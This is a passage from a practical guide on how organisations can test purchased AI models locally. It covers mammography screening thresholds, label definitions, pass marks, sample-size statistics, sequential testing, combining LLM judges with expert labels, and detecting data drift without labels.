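The people who label the cases should not see the model's output first, because a doctor who knows that the software flagged a scan will probably look harder at it. The labelers should also use the buyer's own definition of a true case.

The choice of which cases to count as positive can greatly change the result. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's system on past mammograms from 115,973 women at five UK screening services. When they counted only the cancers that screening had found at the time, the system's sensitivity was 91%. When they also counted cancers found during the next 39 months, it was 54%, compared with 44% for the first of the two human readers.

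Both figures are legitimate, but they measure different things. Some of the later cancers may not have been visible on the original images, in which case no reader could have found them all. The narrower definition treats a cancer that the human readers missed as a healthy case, so if the software flags that woman, the test counts a false alarm. A buyer who takes past staff decisions as the correct answers will therefore penalise a model for correctly flagging cases that staff missed.

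The same label can also mean different things. Barati, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical evaluation and regression test of a commercial deep-learning auto-segmentation model*, tested software that outlines organs for radiotherapy at a Texas cancer hospital. The hospital used the label "spinal cord" for outlines of the spinal canal, the space that contains the cord. Software that outlined the cord itself perfectly would therefore score badly. Someone who knew the hospital's labeling habits had to notice this, because it could not be seen from the scores alone.

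To measure disagreement, two people label some of the same cases independently. Suppose two housing officers each mark 20 of 100 repair requests as urgent, but agree on only 14 of those. They also agree that 74 are routine, so they agree on 88 in all. That sounds high, but two people who marked 20% of requests as urgent at random would agree on about 68. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

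kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is (0.88 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32, or about 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

The same figures limit the pass mark the council can reasonably set. Measured against the first officer's labels, the second officer has a sensitivity of 70%, so a pass mark of 90% would hold the model to a higher standard than a colleague in the same office can meet. The council should first write a clearer definition of "urgent", or have a third person settle the disagreements. *Multidisciplinary Consensus Prostate Contours on Magnetic Resonance Imaging* describes a more elaborate version of this process, in which experts from several specialties agreed on the outline of the prostate in 68 cases. The researchers then tested six AI tools against those outlines, and even the best had volume errors of more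 than 10% for some patients.

### Setting the threshold

British breast screening normally has two people read each mammogram, and recalls women for further tests if the images look suspicious. The Aberdeen researchers ran the model Mia on 55,916 past screening visits from 2016 to 2019. Its AUROC was 0.95, so it was very good at ranking women with cancer above women without it. But at the vendor's threshold it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, whereas the service recalled 5.0%.

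The researchers gave Kheiron a separate set of examinations to calculate a local threshold. With the first local threshold in place, they noticed that Mia's recall rate on four of the five mammography machines had jumped on a particular date. Technical data in the image files showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the machine's software. Mia would have recalled between 8.3% and 13.2% of women each month before the upgrade, and between 23.8% and 38.6% afterwards. Mia had not changed, and the human first readers' recall rates stayed much the same.

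Kheiron then calculated two thresholds, one for each version of the machine software. The researchers tested these thresholds on 45,444 examinations that Kheiron had not used to calculate them, including 303 in which screening had found cancer.

| | Mia, vendor's threshold | Mia, local thresholds | First human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | 48.3% | 13.0% | 5.4% |
| Sensitivity | 98.3% | 91.4% | 86.1% |
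| Specificity | 52.1% | 87.6% | 95.2% |
| PPV | 1.4% | 4.7% | 10.7% |

With the local thresholds, there were about 16,000 fewer recalls and 21 more missed cancers. Mia would also have flagged 47 of 138 cancers that appeared between screening rounds. The study covered only one product at one service. Two of its authors worked for Kheiron, but their influence is unlikely to explain an unflattering result for the company's own threshold.

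A later study by Kelly and colleagues found the same problem with Google's system, which would have recalled 10.9% of women imaged on the Selenia Dimensions, compared with 6.3% on an older Hologic model. The Selenia Dimensions had also caused trouble in Aberdeen, so the problem probably wasn't limited to Mia.

In late 2023, Kelly and colleagues then began running the system at 12 London screening sites, belonging to two services, without letting it influence care. They had chosen its thresholds using data from about 2016. After about two weeks, the system's recall rates at the two services were 11.3% and 12.3%, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The researchers wanted the system's rate to be at most two percentage points above the human rate. After they reset the thresholds, the system just met this target at one service (6.7% against 4.7%) but still missed it at the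 other (10.0% against 4.7%).

Resetting the threshold may not be enough, as Blum and colleagues found with a third product, iCAD's ProFound AI. With one threshold for all machines, its sensitivity was about 90% on Siemens and GE machines but 66% on Philips ones. With a separate threshold for each machine, sensitivity on Philips machines rose to 77%, which the researchers still considered poor. An iCAD executive had told them that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. The 77% figure is based on only 35 cancers, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere between 60% and 90%.

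Blum and colleagues also chose their thresholds and measured the results on the same cases. This makes the results look better than they should, because the best threshold for one set of cases partly fits chance features of that set. A buyer can avoid this by dividing its cases into two parts at the start, setting the threshold on one part and leaving the other untouched until the final test, as the Aberdeen researchers did. Cases from the same person should all go in the same part.

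The method for choosing the threshold also matters. Blum and colleagues maximised the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same value as a point of specificity. When true cases are rare, this gives each missed case far more weight than each false alarm. Their data contained 130 cancers and 22,543 examinations without one, so one missed cancer lowered the index as much as about 173 false alarms. A screening service might accept that ratio, but it should decide for itself, using the exchange rate from step two and the net benefit formula given earlier.

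A neighbouring organisation's threshold may not suit the buyer, as with the Epic sepsis model. If only the vendor can change the threshold, the buyer can still test the vendor's setting on the cases it held back.

### Pass marks

The buyer sets the pass marks before anyone sees the results, because a team that has spent a year on a purchase can usually find a reason to accept 84% instead of 90%.

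A buyer can require the model to do no worse than current practice, within a stated margin. Kelly and colleagues decided in advance that Google's system would pass if they could rule out that either its sensitivity or its specificity was more than five percentage points below the first human reader's. The system passed. Its sensitivity was higher than the reader's, and its specificity was 94.3%, compared with 95.2% for the reader.

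A five-point margin has different effects on the two measures. The human reader raised false alarms for 4.8% of women without cancer. A five-point drop in specificity would raise that to 9.8%, so the system could have passed while flagging about twice as many of these women. When true cases are rare, staff can judge a limit on false alarms per week more easily than a limit on specificity.

The comparison with current practice also needs a limit on how many extra flags are acceptable for each extra cancer caught. In Aberdeen, Mia at the local thresholds caught 16 more of the cancers found by screening than the first human reader did, but it also flagged 3,450 more women, or about 216 for each extra cancer. That may be acceptable if a second reader can quickly dismiss most of the flags, but not if every flag means a hospital visit.

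Each subgroup needs its own pass mark, and the test needs a rule for groups with too few cases. In Kelly and colleagues' study, two groups failed to meet the five-point margin for sensitivity. For women of mixed ethnicity, the system's sensitivity was 4.8 points below the human reader's, but the group had only 21 cancers. For one of ten bands of neighbourhood deprivation, the system's sensitivity was 7 points above the human reader's, but the result was so uncertain that the researchers could not rule out a shortfall of 10 points. Recording either group as a pass or a failure would be misleading. The buyer should allow for a third outcome, "not enough evidence", and decide beforehand how to respond to it. For instance, it could keep the present process for that group while it collects more cases.

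### Difficult and altered cases

A random sample shows how the model performs on routine cases but contains few rare emergencies. In *The Challenge Dataset*, Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues (2022) suggest adding a small set of cases that local experts expect to be difficult for the model. At a community hospital group in Ontario, they collected 410 chest X-rays, about 1% of a year's total. The set included 250 random images, 40 of poor quality, 40 with critical findings and 20 with unusual ones.

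The developer of one model had reported a sensitivity of 96%. The researchers found a gap of 20.7% between reported and local sensitivity, which grew to 43.4% for critical findings and 45.9% for unusual ones. The last two figures are rough, and the gap for unusual findings could plausibly be from 23% to 69%. The researchers also had a radiologist review the individual errors, which included a missed case of air leaking into the space between the lungs. An error like that matters to a hospital even without a precise percentage. The buyer should report difficult cases separately, because including them in the main figure would make the model look worse than it will be on an ordinary day.

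Altered cases test how the model responds to a change the buyer makes on purpose. Mahmood and colleagues recommend including inputs with known faults, such as image artefacts. The buyer can go further by taking a real case and changing one detail:

- Change something that should not matter, such as the tenant's name in a repair request. The answer should stay the same.
- Change something that should matter, such as replacing "dripping tap" with "smell of gas". The answer should change.
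- Break the input, for example by entering blood glucose in the wrong units or submitting a child's scan to a model for adults. The software should reject the case or warn the user.

These checks are cheap, and most don't need a reference label because the buyer compares two outputs for the same case. They find specific faults but can't show how often those faults will occur. They also cover only changes that somebody thinks of, and few people would have thought to test a routine upgrade of a mammography machine. Even hospitals that thought of it could rarely recreate the upgrade's effect on images afterwards, because they seldom keep the unprocessed images.

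### Repeating the test

A pass applies only to the version of the model, the equipment and the time period that were tested. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) that no model is ever validated for good, partly because patients and measurements change over time. A buyer might reasonably question spending months on a test that the next update could make obsolete.

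Such changes are common. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) covers 498 machines in the UK, with data from just over a year. It found seven models, each running between two and seven versions of its software, with seven on the Selenia Dimensions. A hospital with the same machine as Aberdeen therefore could not safely copy Aberdeen's thresholds without checking the software version, and Helsedirektoratet's condition of "identical equipment" is harder to meet than it sounds.

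Updates to the AI itself can help some cases and harm others. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of one product, Transpara, on 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, while giving that score to only slightly more women overall, so it was clearly better on average. Among 200 cancers that appeared between screening rounds, 23 gained the highest score and 24 lost it, so the total with that score went from 90 to 89. A hospital that compared only the totals would have missed these changes.

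In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) propose testing a model at each site before use and at intervals for as long as the site uses it. They point out that many models depend on how a hospital delivers care as well as on biology. If a model that predicts readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they would want to know how that was possible. Their argument for local tests is convincing, but the title goes too far for a buyer, because results from other sites still help the buyer decide which products are worth testing and whether a smaller test will do.

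*Beyond One-Time Validation* (Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues, 2024) suggests repeating the test on a fixed schedule, after events such as a safety incident or a change of equipment, and whenever monitoring shows a shift. The paper adds that this works only if the hospital can get the correct answers with reasonable effort. For high-risk tools, Mahmood and colleagues recommend a full assessment every year. The Hellmeier proposal also relies partly on retraining the model with local data, which a buyer usually can't do. The paper acknowledges that a hospital can stop using a poor model but needs the manufacturer to repair it. Some of the team work for a medical AI company, so they have an interest in a continuing role for manufacturers, but the point holds for most purchased products.

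Repeating a test can take much less work than running it the first time. When the Texas hospital upgraded its radiotherapy software, Barati and colleagues reran the 18 to 21 cases for each part of the body that they had kept from the original test. The software took less than two minutes per patient, and the hospital already had the reference outlines. Most results were similar to before, but in one patient the new version drew the spinal canal along the chest wall, an error that could have done serious harm if nobody had checked the outline. The hospital rejected the breast model, as it had after the first test, partly because the new version had outlined a patient's shoulder as her breast. With so few cases, the test could easily have missed a fault that affected one patient in a hundred.

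Rerunning the AI on stored cases can show whether the AI has changed, but not whether the buyer's equipment or patients have. In Aberdeen, rerunning Mia on images from before the upgrade would have given the same scores, because neither the images nor Mia had changed. After a change of equipment, the buyer needs to test the AI on new cases, so whoever maintains the equipment has to tell whoever tests the AI. The Aberdeen researchers learned about the upgrades only when they looked for the cause of the extra recalls.

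## How many local cases are enough?

If a hospital runs a purchased model on 100 past cases and the model gets 90 right, another 100 cases from the same records might have given 85 or 94. How many cases the hospital needs depends mostly on how close the model's performance is to the minimum the hospital would accept. Twenty patients who have the condition are usually enough to expose a model that misses four in ten of them, but telling a model that detects 85% of such patients from one that detects 90% takes nearly 300.

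### The range around a result

A confidence interval gives the true values that are compatible with a test result. If a model's true accuracy is *p*, the probability that it gets exactly *k* of *n* independent cases right is:

P(*k*) = [*n*! ÷ (*k*! × (*n* − *k*)!)] × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

The exact 95% interval comes from trying different values of the true accuracy, *p*. A model with a true accuracy of 82.4% would get 90 or more out of 100 right only 2.5% of the time, and a model with a true accuracy of 95.1% would get 90 or fewer right 2.5% of the time. The interval runs from about 82% to 95%. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.025, 90, 11) gives the lower limit and BETA.INV(0.975, 91, 10) gives the upper limit.

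| Correct answers | Compatible true accuracy |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 55% to almost 100% |
| 45 of 50 | 78% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 82% to 95% |
| 360 of 400 | 87% to 93% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88% to 92% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many labeled cases, so the first hundred narrow it far more than the next hundred do.

The precision of a measure depends on how many of the tested patients count towards it. If a hospital tests a model on 1,000 patients and 3% have the condition, sensitivity is calculated from only 30 people. If the model catches 27 of them, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 73% to 98%. The same test would estimate a specificity of 90% to within about two percentage points, because 970 of the patients don't have the condition.

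The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. If 25 patients contribute four scans each, a model that misreads one of a patient's scans will probably misread that patient's other scans too. If errors on the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 scans carry as much information as 40 independent ones (100 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 40). The simplest remedy is to use one case per person.

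### When the test finds no failures

Even if a test shows no serious errors, such as a gas leak marked as routine, the model may still make them. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons who reported no complications that if *n* cases produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*.

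This "rule of three" approximates an exact formula, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper limit:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

A buyer needs 59 cases with no failures to support the statement "fails less than 5% of the time" with 95% confidence, and 299 to support "less than 1%". These figures use a one-sided confidence limit because the buyer is only concerned that the failure rate might be too high. If a council finds 20 past reports of gas leaks and the model marks all 20 as urgent, the council can rule out only a miss rate above 14%.

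A test that allows one failure needs 93 cases instead of 59 to support a claim of "less than 5%". The buyer has to choose between those plans before testing, because a team that plans for 59 cases, sees a failure and then continues to 93 has given the model two chances to pass.

### Pass marks and the two kinds of error

A hospital that needs a sensitivity of at least 80% has to set its pass mark above 80% to protect itself from accepting a weaker model. If the pass mark were 40 of 50 true cases, a model with a true sensitivity of 75% would pass about 26% of the time.

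Suppose the hospital allows at most 5 misses in 50 cases. A model with 80% sensitivity now passes only about 5% of the time, but a model with 90% sensitivity, which the hospital would want, passes only about 62% of the time. With the number of cases fixed, the hospital can reduce its chance of accepting a poor model only by increasing its chance of rejecting a good one. If it allows up to 7 misses, the good model's chance of passing rises to 88%, but the poor model's rises to 19%.

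More cases reduce both. Throughout the table below, a good model is one with 90% sensitivity. The plans with 40, 86 and 288 cases come from *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk* (Truett, 2013), a guide for US military testers.

| Poor model's sensitivity | True cases | Misses allowed | Poor model passes | Good model passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 4 | 5% | 96% |
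| 75% | 40 | 6 | 10% | 90% |
| 80% | 50 | 5 | 5% | 62% |
| 80% | 86 | 12 | 10% | 91% |
| 80% | 100 | 13 | 5% | 88% |
| 85% | 288 | 35 | 10% | 90% |

A buyer can check any test plan with one spreadsheet formula. BINOM.DIST(13, 100, 0.2, TRUE) gives the chance that a model which misses 20% of true cases will pass a test that has 100 of these cases and allows up to 13 misses.

The buyer has to name two sensitivity levels, one at which a model should pass and one at which it should fail. Truett shows that when testers name only one, a good model can have a high chance of failing. Suppose the requirement is 90%, and the buyer wants only about a one-in-ten chance of passing a model that is exactly at that level. A test with 50 cases can then allow at most two misses, and a model with 95% sensitivity, which exceeds the requirement, would pass just 54% of the time.

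A model whose sensitivity falls between the two levels may pass or fail. One with 85% sensitivity passes the 100-case plan about 35% of the time, so the buyer should choose levels far enough apart that the difference matters, but close enough that either result would be acceptable for a model between them. Truett advises against concluding anything from such a plan except accept or reject. That seems too strict for a test of fixed size, since the buyer can calculate the exact confidence interval from the same cases and see whether the model passed narrowly.

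How to divide the risk depends on what the hospital would use if it rejected the model. If that is an overstretched manual process that misses 40% of cases, rejecting a good model does real harm. If the current process works well, the hospital can be stricter.

### Rare cases and small groups

At a prevalence of 3%, finding 100 true cases takes about 3,300 consecutive records on average, and roughly 3,900 for a 95% chance of getting at least 100. Not all of these records need labels, because a few hundred non-cases are enough to measure specificity.

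If its records already show who had the condition, the hospital can test the model on all 100 true cases and a random 300 of the 3,233 others, an approach called enriched sampling. If the model flags 80 of the true cases and 30 of the 300 others, its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 90%.

Only the PPV needs correcting. In the sample, 80 of 110 flags are correct, or 73%. But each of the 300 sampled non-cases represents nearly 11 of the 3,233 non-cases, so the 30 false alarms represent about 323. The real PPV is 80 ÷ (80 + 323), or 20%. The general rule is to weight each sampled record by one divided by its chance of being selected.

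Often nobody knows which cases the model should flag until someone labels them. The buyer can instead take one sample from the cases the model flags and another from those it doesn't. Suppose a council runs a model on 10,000 past repair requests and the model flags 1,000 as urgent. Housing officers label 200 flagged requests and 200 unflagged ones, and find that 50 of the flagged requests and 2 of the unflagged ones are urgent.

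| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Labelled | 200 | 200 |
| Urgent among those labelled | 50 | 2 |
| Weight | 5 | 45 |
| Estimated urgent requests | 250 | 90 |

Without weights, the model seems to have caught 50 of 52 urgent requests, or 96%. With weights, the estimate is 250 of 340, or 74%. The weighted figure is the right one, but it depends heavily on the few urgent requests found among those the model did not flag. If the officers had found one instead of two, the estimate would have been 85%, and with three it would have been 65%. A council that cares about missed cases should therefore spend most of its labels on unflagged requests. Labelling only flagged requests, as naturally happens when staff review alerts, gives the PPV but not the sensitivity.

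Subgroups make the shortage worse. If a tenth of a hospital's 100 true cases come from one ethnic group, only 10 cases are available to measure the model's sensitivity for that group. If the model catches 9 of them, its true sensitivity for the group could be anywhere from 55% to almost 100%. Getting 100 true cases from that group would take about 33,000 consecutive patients. The rule of three applies within subgroups too, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials. The British breast-screening study described earlier had 21 cancers among women of mixed ethnicity. Even if the AI had caught all 21, its true miss rate in that group could have been as high as 13%.

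Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a good model has a 5% chance of failing the test in any one group by bad luck, it has about a 40% chance of failing in at least one of ten groups. A buyer can lower that chance by testing only the groups it has reason to worry about, or by treating a single failure as grounds for collecting more cases from that group.

### Published guidance on sample size

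For years, the usual advice for external validation was to use a fixed minimum number of cases. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, repeatedly drew samples of different sizes from a large dataset and recommended at least 100 true cases, and ideally 200 or more. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites older advice to have at least 100 true cases and 100 non-cases, and preferably more than 250 of each.

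Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, consider these numbers a starting point but prefer to calculate the sample size for each model and setting. The person planning the test enters the expected share of true cases, the expected AUROC and score calibration, the spread of the model's predicted probabilities, and how narrow each confidence interval should be. Free software then calculates the sample size needed for each measure, and the largest is the minimum for the test.

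Their example is a model that predicts which adults in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate. They expected 43% of these patients to deteriorate and the model to have an AUROC of 0.77.

| What the test should measure | Patients | Patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 347 | 149 |
| Total deteriorations against total predicted | 423 | 182 |
| Calibration slope | 949 | 408 |
| Net benefit at a 10% threshold | 38 | 16 |
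| Net benefit at a 30% threshold | 407 | 175 |

The requirement of 949 patients comes from the calibration slope, which shows whether predictions are too extreme. In simulations with 100 patients, a perfectly calibrated model could look badly wrong. Among patients given a risk below 5%, the observed rate ranged from about 0% to 30%. With 949 patients, observed rates varied by about 5 to 15 percentage points across most of the risk scale. With 2,137 patients, they still varied by about 5 to 10 points, and Riley and colleagues doubted that this improvement would justify collecting the extra data.

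Some buyers need fewer than 949 cases. A hospital that will show doctors the probability itself needs good evidence on calibration. But a hospital that will use the model only to flag patients above a fixed threshold can base its sample size on sensitivity, false alarms or net benefit at that threshold, which may take far fewer cases. The figure of 38 is unusually low because a 10% threshold would flag about nine in ten of these patients, so the model hardly changes the decision.

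The hardest input to guess is the spread of predicted probabilities, and Riley and colleagues suggest a pilot study if nothing is known about it. A buyer can run the model on recent local cases and look at the scores before anyone labels the cases. The buyer also doesn't need to know how the model works. *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* points out that a model's complexity doesn't affect how many cases the test needs, so a large neural network needs no more than a simple checklist with the same performance.

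If the hospital has a fixed set of old records, it can use the number of records to calculate how precise the result will be. Either way, it should allow for incomplete records. If 5% will lack an outcome or an input, the hospital needs 999 records to get 949 usable cases.

### Stopping early

Labels often arrive a few at a time, and staff will want to look at the results as they come in. This is harmless if the number of cases stays fixed, but stopping when the figures look good can make the model seem better than it is.

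Under the plan with 100 true cases and 13 misses allowed, a buyer might also check after the first 50 cases and accept the model at once if it has missed 5 or fewer. Each check alone would pass a model with 80% sensitivity about 5% of the time. Together they would pass it about 8% of the time, because a poor model has two chances to pass by luck. A buyer who checked after every new case by the same 5% standard, with no limit on the number of cases, would almost certainly accept the model eventually.

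Under the same plan, the model fails once it has missed 14 cases, so the buyer can stop labelling at that point without changing either error rate. A model with 80% sensitivity will usually reach 14 misses after about 70 cases.

Sequential tests go further by setting boundaries that allow for repeated looks. The classic version compares how likely the results so far would be under the good model and the poor one. With levels of 90% and 80%, and a 10% risk of each error, the calculation comes down to a running score:

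- Add 1 for each true case the model catches.
- Subtract 5.9 for each one it misses.
- Accept the model if the score reaches 18.7, and reject it if the score falls to −18.7.

A model passes immediately if it catches its first 19 cases and fails if it misses its first four. On average the test takes a little under 50 true cases whether the model is good or poor, compared with 86 for the fixed plan with similar risks. ISO (2006), the international standards body, describes sequential plans as having the smallest average sample size of all plans with similar statistical properties. Some runs are long, especially when the true sensitivity is about 85%, and a later standard from ISO (2017) includes "curtailment values" that limit their length.

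*Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, from the British standards body BSI, assumes that failures occur randomly and independently. A buyer using old records should therefore shuffle them first, so that one bad week does not decide the result. If outcomes take three years to arrive, as in breast screening, stopping early on new cases saves little. Stopping early also leaves the buyer with less information about the model's sensitivity. A model that passes after 19 straight successes has an observed sensitivity of 100%, but that figure is too high to quote because the test stopped when the results were good.

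### Combining a cheap judge with a few experts

Expert labels are expensive, but automatic judgements may cost almost nothing. A council that has bought a tool for drafting replies to residents could have a language model grade 10,000 drafts overnight, while its own officers might grade 200.

Relying on the automatic judge alone is risky. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), researchers had a judge grade the same answers each time and changed only the balance of "yes" and "no" verdicts in the examples they showed it. Examples skewed towards "yes" raised the measured accuracy by 26.8 percentage points on one benchmark. A larger sample would only have made the wrong figure look more precise. In every application in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), treating machine predictions as the truth produced a confidence interval that missed the true value.

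That paper's alternative, usually shortened to PPI, uses the experts to measure the judge's error and then subtracts it. For a simple average, such as the share of acceptable replies, the estimate is:

estimate = (judge's average on the unlabelled cases) + (average of expert minus judge on the labelled cases)

Suppose the judge approves 88% of 10,000 drafts. Officers and the judge both grade another 200 drafts, chosen at random from the same period.

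| | Officers approve | Officers reject |
|---|---|---|
| Judge approves | 155 | 19 |
| Judge rejects | 5 | 21 |

The officers approve 160 of the 200, or 80%, and the judge approves 174, or 87%. The judge's approval rate is therefore 7 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 88% − 7%, or 81%.

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance of this estimate, which determines the width of its interval:

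variance = (variance of the judge's verdicts ÷ number of unlabelled cases) + (variance of expert minus judge ÷ number of labelled cases)

With 10,000 unlabelled drafts, the first term is tiny. The second gives a margin of about 4.7 points either way, compared with 5.5 points for the officers' labels alone.

An improved version, *PPI++* (2023), adds a weight, λ, that reduces the judge's influence when its verdicts are unreliable:

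estimate = expert average + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled cases − judge's average on labelled cases)

At λ = 0 the judge has no influence, and at λ = 1 the result is ordinary PPI. In the example the best weight is about 0.7, which gives an estimate of 80.7% with a margin of 4.5 points. Without the judge, the council would have needed about 300 expert labels for the same precision. Under a rule of thumb from Chen and colleagues, the share of labels saved is roughly the square of the correlation between judge and expert. Here that is 34%, even though the judge agreed with the officers on 88% of drafts.

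The saving shrinks when errors are rare, and a buyer testing a decent product will usually be in that position. For yes-or-no judgements, the squared correlation follows from the share of bad replies (*p*) and the judge's sensitivity and specificity in detecting them:

squared correlation = *p*² × (sensitivity − *q*)² ÷ [*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*)]

where *q* = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*) is the share of replies the judge marks as bad. A judge that catches 80% of bad replies and wrongly marks 10% of good ones saves about 49% of the labels if half the replies are bad. If 3% are bad, it saves about 13%. Ordinary PPI, without the weight, would do active harm in the second case, and the buyer would need more than three times as many labels as with no judge at all. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which uses a related correction, also found the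 largest advantage near 50% accuracy.

Papers disagree about whether the weighted version can ever do worse than the labels alone. *PPI++* claims that its intervals "always improve" on those from labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that this holds only as the number of labels grows large, because the buyer has to estimate λ from the same few labels. For data that follow a bell curve, the judge helps only if the correlation exceeds 1 ÷ √(*n* − 2), or about 0.24 with 20 labels. The paper also found that using the same labels to choose λ and calculate the interval tends to make the interval too narrow. Its remedy is to choose λ on one half of the labels, calculate the estimate on the other half, then swap the halves and average the results. A buyer with 50 labels and 3% bad replies has a more basic problem, because about one time in five the experts would see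 no bad replies.

The experts' cases must also be a fair sample. If officers grade only the replies that residents complained about, they measure the judge's error on those replies and apply it to all the others. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) describes versions that allow some kinds of case to be labelled more often than others, using the same weighting as enriched sampling, but every kind of case must have some chance of selection. The buyer also cannot adjust the judge's instructions until its grades match the 200 expert labels and then use those same labels to correct it, because the judge will look more accurate on those cases than it is on others.

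A buyer choosing between two products can use the same method on the difference between them. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested this on machine translation and found that running both systems on the same texts generally worked better than running them on separate ones. The method then depends on whether the judge and the experts agree about how much better one answer is than the other, which is harder than telling good answers from bad. For a single pass-or-fail decision, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) measures the judge's error rates on a small set of expert labels and builds them into the test. Most buyers would want help with the statistics in both methods, and for a saving of 13%, labelling a few more cases would be simpler.

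### Errors that more cases cannot repair

All these calculations deal with chance. A larger sample narrows the interval around whatever the test measures, even if that is the wrong thing.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with a disease, but its doctors order the confirming biopsy for only the 700 with obvious signs. The model catches 95% of those 700 and half of the other 300, so its real sensitivity is about 82%. If the hospital tested the model only on patients who had a biopsy, it would measure 95%, with a confidence interval from about 93% to 96%. Song and colleagues found that when a case's chance of being labeled depends on its unknown true answer, every method they tried was biased, including one that used only expert labels. To correct the figure, the hospital would have to find out what happened to some of the patients who had no biopsy.

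Wrong labels cause a similar problem, which is worse when the condition is rare. Suppose a buyer tests a perfect model on 10,000 patients, 300 of whom have the condition. If the labellers wrongly mark 1% of the healthy patients as ill, they add 97 false cases. The model correctly leaves those 97 unflagged, so its measured sensitivity is 300 ÷ 397, or 76%. It would still be 76% with a million patients. Having a second person check all 397 positive labels would help more than labelling another 10,000 patients.

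A test on past cases, however large, cannot show how a model will perform after a later change, such as the software upgrade in Aberdeen. The guarantees of conformal prediction, which gives a list of possible answers for each case, also depend on new cases resembling old ones. A buyer with a fixed labelling budget should therefore keep some of it for after the purchase. Twenty true cases collected after an upgrade would usually reveal a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 60%, but probably not a fall to 85%.

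## Can a buyer spot failure without labelled cases?

Without labelled cases, a buyer can often tell that its cases or the model's outputs have changed, but it can't be sure whether the model still works well enough. Label-free checks are still worth running because they cost little and can start on the first day, while a reference label may take years to arrive. The checks differ mainly in what the buyer needs to run them.

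| Check | What the buyer needs |
|---|---|
| Missing fields, wrong units, share of cases flagged | Inputs and outputs |
| Statistical comparison with the vendor's cases | A sample of those cases, without labels |
| Accuracy estimated from confidence | The model's scores, and labelled cases from somewhere else |
| Second opinion | Another model for the same task |
| Tests that force a model to disagree | The vendor's training data, or the means to alter the model |

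### Broken inputs and unusual outputs

The simplest checks are for faults in the data. The buyer counts how often each field is empty, looks for impossible values, and confirms that every file opens and contains what it should. Comparing a hospital's average glucose reading with the one in the vendor's documentation is enough to catch mismatched units.

The share of cases flagged is almost as easy to watch. In Aberdeen, the researchers traced a jump in the breast-screening model's recall rate to the machine upgrade. A buyer can also calculate how much the share would vary by chance. If a model normally flags 12% of cases, about 95% of batches of 1,000 will contain between 100 and 140 flagged cases, so a batch with 200 needs an explanation.

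A steady share of cases flagged is less informative. Where 20% of cases are true, a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 24% of all cases. If its sensitivity fell to 60% and its specificity to 85%, it would still flag 24% but miss twice as many true cases. The share can also change when the model's error rates stay the same, as in the earlier example, where it halved because the buyer had fewer true cases.

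If a model sorts cases into many categories, the buyer can also check how it spreads cases among them. When local cases differ from the training data, a model may put most of them into a few categories and still be confident in every answer. In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) found that measures combining confidence with this spread generally tracked accuracy better than either did alone. They warn that such measures may work less well when some categories are much rarer than others, which is common in medicine.

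### Comparing local cases with the vendor's

If the vendor supplies a sample of its own cases, the buyer can test whether the local ones differ. For a numeric field such as age, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the value where the two groups differ most in the share of people below it. If 40% of the vendor's patients and 55% of the buyer's are under 60, and no other age gives a larger gap, the result is 0.15. With 100 patients in each group, a gap that size could easily be chance, because it has to reach about 0.19 to be significant at the usual 5% level. With 1,000 in each group, about 0.06 is enough. A buyer who tests ten fields should divide the 5% by ten to avoid too many false alarms.

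Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several versions of this test on handwritten digits and small photographs. They added noise, rotated images or removed some images of one category, then measured how often each version detected the change. The best version overall compared a classifier's probabilities for the images rather than the images themselves. It detected 47% of the changes from 100 images and 70% from 1,000. When the researchers used only the classifier's final answers, detection fell to 22% and 46%, so a buyer who sees only those answers is at a disadvantage. Even with probabilities, the test detected only 54% of small changes from 10,000 images.

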